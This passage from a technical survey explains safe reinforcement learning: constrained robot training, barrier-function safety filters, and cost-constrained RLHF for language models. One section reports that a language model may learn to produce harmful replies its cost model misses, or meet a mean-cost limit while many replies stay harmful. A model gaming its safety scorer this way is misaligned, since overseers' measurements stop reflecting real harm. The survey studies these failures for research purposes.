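On 100 random grid worlds with 64 states each, no CAP policy exceeded the cost limit during training, while every fixed value of w led to some violations. The harder tests were a half-cheetah with a speed limit and a racing car that receives only images as input and must never skid. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps.

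| Task and method | Training episodes | Episodes over the limit | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 0 | 670 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 |
| Half-cheetah, FOCOPS | 1,000 | 202.8 | 1,591 |
| Racing, CAP | 200 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | 101.3 | −3.2 |
| Racing, FOCOPS | 200 | 172 | 16.2 |

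Over the first 100 half-cheetah episodes, PPO-Lagrangian was safer than CAP, but only because its robot could not yet run fast enough to break the limit. To reach a return similar to CAP's, PPO-Lagrangian needed ten times as many episodes and broke the limit in 108 of them. CAP's advantage on this task comes mostly from learning quickly. In the racing task, CAP skidded in nearly half of its training episodes. Ma and colleagues note that with a limit of zero, exploration always violates the constraint at first. With w fixed at 10, the agent was too cautious to learn either task.

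### Barrier functions and safety filters

When the designer can describe the dangerous states, a control barrier function offers more direct protection. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not. In discrete time, the condition on each step is

$$h(s') \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

so no step may use up more than a fraction η of the remaining margin. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h may rise or fall as long as it never becomes negative.

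Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, and h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5. With η = 0.25, h may fall by at most a quarter in each step, so it never drops below zero and the robot never gets closer than 0.5 metres. At 2.5 metres, h = 2, so the robot can move up to 0.5 metres closer. If it moves the full 0.5 metres, h falls to 1.5 and the limit for the next step is 0.375 metres.

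A safety filter can enforce this condition by solving a small optimisation problem at each step for the action a closest to the policy's proposal:

$$\min_{a,\;\varepsilon \ge 0}\; \|a - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 + k\,\varepsilon^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat s') \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s) - \varepsilon$$

Here ŝ′ is the model's predicted next state, and k is a large weight. If the policy's action would move 0.8 metres towards the wall, the filter shortens the move to 0.5 metres. When the model and h are both linear in the action, choosing the filtered action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within a control step. Chow and colleagues' action projection works similarly but tests a learned estimate of expected cost instead of a barrier.

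The slack ε handles the case where no action meets the condition. Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from the wall and moving so fast that it travels another 0.6 metres even under full braking. Then h falls from 0.2 to −0.4 at best. With slack, the filter returns full braking instead of failing to return an action, but the violation still occurs. It is better to subtract the stopping distance in h, so that braking starts earlier.

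Slack also weakens the constraint slightly when a safe action exists. With k = 100, the filter in the wall example allows a move of 0.503 metres instead of 0.5, because the squared penalty on a tiny slack is almost zero. Penalizing the slack itself instead of its square avoids this if the penalty weight is large enough.

The filter can also cause deadlock. If the robot is heading straight for the centre of a round flower bed, the nearest safe action at the edge is to stop. The policy then keeps proposing the same move, the filter keeps blocking it, and the robot never goes round the bed. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock and the lack of a feasible action among the open problems for barrier filters. When a filter must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition, this may conflict with the barrier condition, so designers often allow slack in the Lyapunov condition and keep the barrier strict.

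### Filters in recent experiments

Filters usually need a model of the system. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns one from a million stored transitions before the agent starts to act. Its filter then corrects a TRPO agent's actions, with a safety margin for the model's uncertainty. The experiments compared CAPSULE with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS with a budget of zero, training on three speed-limit tasks for a million steps with five seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on all three tasks, though not zero, and comparable returns.

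These counts come from ten evaluation episodes after each update, so they do not include everything that happened in training. They also exclude any violations that occurred while collecting the million stored transitions that serve as prior knowledge, which is as much experience as the agent gathered itself.

The margin may also fail in states unlike the training data, where a learned model can be wrong. Models trained in parallel usually disagree in such states. CAPSULE trains several models, but its margin uses the average of the noise that each one predicts, not the disagreement between them. The published formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. If h is the speed limit minus the speed, this lowers the predicted speed and makes the filter less strict when the model's predictions are less certain.

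Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, combines a filter with a CVaR objective for an agent that trades to offset the risk of an options portfolio. The CVaR level α falls from 10% to 2.5% during training. The filter enforces hard limits at every trade, such as limits on leverage and on how quickly positions may change.

In simulated markets, Zhang reports zero violations of the hard limits whenever the filter's problem had a solution without slack. This follows from the proof if the filter keeps a large enough reserve for model error. For example, if predictions can be off by 0.1 and h changes by at most 2 per unit, the reserve must be at least 0.2. It is more informative to know how often a solution exists, but Zhang says only that failures are rare. When one occurs, the method adds a penalty to the reward and logs the event, but no longer guarantees the limits.

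The filter and the tail objective serve different purposes, at least in these entirely synthetic markets. With an ordinary average objective in place of the tail objective, the filter still enforced the hard limits but did not reliably reduce the worst losses. Without the extra restrictions that tighten near an option's expiry, the filter's problem had a solution less often.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, let the agent learn when to use a protective action. One controller minimises the average cost of the task, such as the time to reach a goal. A second, the emergency controller, maximises

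$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \log P(\text{no unsafe state in } n \text{ steps})$$

against the worst choice the first controller could make. This quantity is zero if the system never becomes unsafe. With a 1% chance of an unsafe state on every step, it is about −0.01, and the system survives 100 steps only 37% of the time. The problem has the same exponential form as entropic risk, so a version of Q-learning can solve it.

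The tests used a grid of 25 cells and a simplified car task with 169 safe states. Over 100 seeds, the final policies had zero probability of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions, while two earlier methods had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often. But the emergency controller had only two options, Normal and Shield, and Shield blocks any move into an unsafe state. The agent mainly had to discover that Shield works. A designer who already knew this could have left Shield on from the first step and had no violations, though movement would have been somewhat less reliable.

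The guarantee explicitly excludes exploratory training. The agent chose its emergency option at random 10% of the time, so even after learning to prefer Shield, it would switch Shield off on 5% of training steps. The convergence proof also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions in every safe state, including unshielded moves next to a hazard, so it requires violations during training.

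### Blocking an action or discouraging it

Even when a filter and a shaped reward encode the same danger, only the filter can block a harmful action that the agent chooses at random. Suppose an agent has ten actions, one of them harmful, and acts at random 10% of the time. However large the penalty, it will choose the harmful action by chance on 1% of steps, or ten times on average in a 1,000-step episode. A filter with a correct model would block every one of these choices. Lyapunov terms in the reward have the same limitation as penalties because they change only which actions the agent prefers.

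However, a policy trained with a filter may still be unsafe without it. If the policy proposes a move of 0.8 metres, the filter allows only 0.5 and the algorithm records the action as 0.8, the agent learns that 0.8 is harmless and would hit the wall if the filter were removed. Narava and colleagues avoid this by recording the action that the robot actually took. They also train a second network to reproduce past corrections, so that the agent relies less on the filter over time. Zhang's penalty for slack teaches the agent to avoid states in which the filter has no safe action left.

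Mistakes in the designer's knowledge also affect the two approaches differently. If h wrongly marks a safe corridor as dangerous, a strict filter permanently keeps the agent out of it, whereas an agent with a penalty may still use it when the reward is high enough. If h omits a real danger, the filter gives no protection from it, while a penalty on observed cost can discourage the agent after the first accident.

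## What happens when language models are trained under cost constraints?

Training under a cost constraint makes language models much less likely to give harmful replies. However, the usual constraint limits only the mean score from a learned cost model, so a language model can satisfy it while still giving many harmful replies. Methods that penalise each harmful reply, or focus on the worst ones, have done better in small experiments. The improvement tends to look smaller when something other than the cost model scores the replies.

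### From robots to replies

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete reply is an episode. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce the reward because no simulator supplies one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score replies in line with their choices.

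A single score mixes two aims that can conflict, since a thorough answer to a question about committing a crime is both helpful and harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had people judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model R on the first set of judgements and a cost model C on the second, and fine-tuned the language model as a CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

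Here x is a prompt and y is a reply. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, π_ref, and β sets how strongly that change is penalized. PPO trains the model while the Lagrangian method adjusts λ.

The cost model learns which of two replies is more harmful and whether each reply is harmful in any of 14 categories. For the second task, it models the probability that a reply with cost C is harmful as 1/(1 + e^−C), so a cost of 2 corresponds to 88%, a cost of −2 to 12%, and a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful.

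Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of its replies after the third round. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. From the second round, the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful replies from the model, so the improvement reflects new data as well as the constraint.

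In a first-round comparison, Safe RLHF also beat seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, a fixed weight should be enough here. The KL term gives each λ exactly one best policy:

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}$$

The tie that kept a fixed weight from selecting the delivery robot's mixed policy therefore cannot occur here. Safe RLHF probably did better because of how λ changed during training, or because none of the seven weights was suitable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

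Other work has extended or simplified the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the problem that Lagrangian guarantees often apply to an average over training, but developers deploy the final model.

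### Why a limit on mean cost is weak

For the robots, cost was never negative, so a budget of zero ruled out any cost. The same budget is much looser for language models because harmless replies can have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Suppose nine replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5. The mean is −0.4, which is within a budget of zero even though one reply in ten is harmful.

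A stricter budget does not reliably solve this. With a budget of −1, the model could pass by lowering the scores of the nine safe replies to −2, which would bring the mean to −1.3 without changing the harmful reply. A lower score on a safe reply may mean only that the cost model is more certain the reply is safe, so it does not make up for harm elsewhere.

A language model can meet a limit on mean cost while still giving many unsafe replies. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started one experiment from a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with a limit on mean cost did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint.

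### Penalising each harmful reply

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces C in the penalty with max(0, C), so safe replies can no longer offset harmful ones. In the example, this raises the average penalty from −0.4 to 0.5, and it can reach zero only if every reply is safe. Dai and colleagues also started with a constraint on every reply, but relaxed it to a constraint on the mean because the stricter version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

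RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains on safe replies for helpfulness alone, and on unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The penalty weight never falls but has a fixed maximum, so training can still end with some harmful replies.

The table shows results for Alpaca-7B and for Llama3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

| Model and training | Mean cost | Harmful replies, by cost model | Harmful replies, by GPT-4 |
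|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's mean cost well below zero, but the cost model still scored almost a quarter of its replies as harmful. RePO produced fewer harmful replies in every comparison, and its average helpfulness score was slightly higher than before training. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used a Safe RLHF model that others had released.

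### Training on the worst replies

CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of replies, is another way to stop good replies from cancelling out bad ones. In the ten-reply example, CVaR is 5 for the worst tenth, 2 for the worst fifth and 0.2 for the worst half, all of which exceed a limit of zero.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train on whole batches at first and then gradually narrow training to the lowest-scoring replies, following the schedule in Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR. They use no separate cost or budget. They train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments without toxicity.

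On the most negative film prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Both trained results are averages over three seeds, with spreads of about 0.4 and 0.5. Toxicity scores on the worst prompts also improved. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed a smaller gain on the film task, from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single run. Chaudhary and colleagues do not report the share of harmful replies. Their "worst" cases are the hardest prompts, not the worst of many replies to one prompt.

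Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR separately to the replies for each prompt. Their model takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution without retraining. Most of their tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. On a task whose only aim was to reduce harm, they compared the average cost of the worst 20% of replies:

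| Training | Average cost of the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.83 |
| Fixed α = 0.9, close to the mean | −5.57 |
| Fixed α = 0.1 | −8.48 |
| Adjustable α | −8.54 |

Training close to the mean made the worst replies clearly worse than training for a small α did, and one adjustable model did about as well as the small-α model. But the averages for all three trained models are below zero, so they do not show how many individual replies were harmful. The task also did not measure helpfulness, so a vague reply could have scored well.

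Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the distribution of costs. If Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of replies stay below, their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; 10$$

The weights w determine how much each part of the cost distribution counts. With equal weights, safety compensation can return, meaning that very safe replies can offset harmful ones. For example, if every reply from the original model costs 0, a new model with 90% of replies at −12 and 10% at +5 scores 10.8 and passes, even though a tenth of its replies have become more harmful. If the weights count only the worst tenth of replies, the new model scores 0 and fails.

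The experiments, which used a 3-billion-parameter model and three seeds, fit this analysis. The cost model scored 93% of replies as safe after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF in 29% of cases, worse in 25% and tied in the rest. That difference was smaller than the spread across seeds.

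### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test between training and release. Their method, HC-RLHF, works in three steps:

1. Set aside some prompts for the test.
2. Train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit.
3. Generate replies to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on mean cost. If the bound is above the limit, return no model.

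The bound for n test replies is

$$\text{mean cost} + t\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where t depends on δ, the permitted probability of releasing a model whose true mean cost is over the limit. The theorem assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large n, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

The guarantee covers only the mean cost, so a model can pass while still giving harmful replies. Suppose 4,000 test replies have the same proportions as the ten-reply example. The standard deviation is 1.8, so with δ = 0.1 the upper bound on the mean is about −0.36, and the model passes even though 10% of its replies are harmful. More test data makes the estimate of the mean more certain but does not reduce the share of harmful replies. The same procedure could instead test that share directly. If 2% of 4,000 replies were harmful, the upper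 bound on the share would be about 2.3%.

A cost of zero also has a less definite meaning in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons between replies, and adding the same number to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged.

In 30 trials with the allowed failure probability set at δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the cost limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be a 4% chance of 30 straight successes. However, every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test can reject an unsafe model. The cost model scored 97% to 99% of replies from three small models as safe. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of replies to 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF in 29%.

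### When the cost model is wrong

A simulator can detect whether its robot has hit a pillar, but a cost model estimates a human judgement, and people often disagree. In Dai and colleagues' study, labellers agreed on safety about two thirds of the time. The combined cost model used for evaluation correctly classified 86% of test replies as safe or harmful, and picked the more harmful of two replies 70% of the time.

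Training can concentrate these errors. Suppose half of 1,000 replies are harmful and the cost model misclassifies 14% of each kind. If training eliminates every reply that the cost model flags, 430 harmless and 70 harmful replies remain. The cost model flags none of these, although 14% are harmful. The true rate would be higher if the language model learned to produce more harmful replies that the cost model misses.

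The results for RePO and Safe RLHF are consistent with this effect. Safe RLHF cut Alpaca's harmful replies by 83% according to the cost model, but by only 36% according to GPT-4. RePO cut them by 93% and 63%, respectively. GPT-4 scored replies to a partly different set of prompts and may have applied a stricter standard, so exploitation of the cost model is only one possible explanation for the gaps.

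Different papers may also share the same errors, because Peng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) all use cost models released by the Safe RLHF project. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exploit flaws in the scores, but a separate language model they used to judge safety ranked the methods in much the same way.

Focusing on the tail can make bad feedback more damaging. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an adversary who reverses up to M of the human comparisons that an agent learns from. Their bound on the total loss in CVaR over K episodes contains two main terms:

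$$\frac{D}{k}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} \;+\; \frac{D\,M}{k\,\alpha}$$

D is the number of features that determine the reward, and k measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in reward. The first term comes from learning itself, and the second comes from the reversed labels. With α = 0.05, the second term is 20 times as large as it would be for the mean, because an error in the few worst outcomes receives up to 20 times the weight.

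One proposed remedy gives less weight to the comparisons the agent is most uncertain about. With 20 reversed labels in 6,000 episodes, its loss was about half that of a version that weighted all comparisons equally. The test used an artificial two-step task with nine choices, so it did not measure how often a language model gives harmful replies or show how much the method would help one.

### Why results after training matter most

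A harmful reply during this kind of training normally goes to a scoring model instead of a user, so it harms no one directly. People who label replies do read some of them, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings to help their labellers cope with stress. But there is no equivalent of a robot breaking equipment while it learns, so cumulative violations during training matter less than how the finished model behaves on new prompts.

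Among these studies, only Dai and colleagues report a harm rate based on human labels. Their method handled single exchanges but not longer conversations, where a user can rephrase a request after a refusal.

### Lyapunov functions and language models

Little or no published work appears to train a language model with a Lyapunov function. Despite its title, *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) presents a way to adapt safe reinforcement learning agents, which learn from stored data, while they are in use.

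One obstacle is that RLHF usually scores a reply only once, at the end. If the whole reply counts as one action, Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov constraint becomes a separate limit on mean cost for each prompt. A safe reply could then still offset a harmful reply to the same prompt, but no longer one to a different prompt. A token-by-token version would need a critic to predict the final cost of an unfinished reply, and the critic's errors would add to the cost model's.
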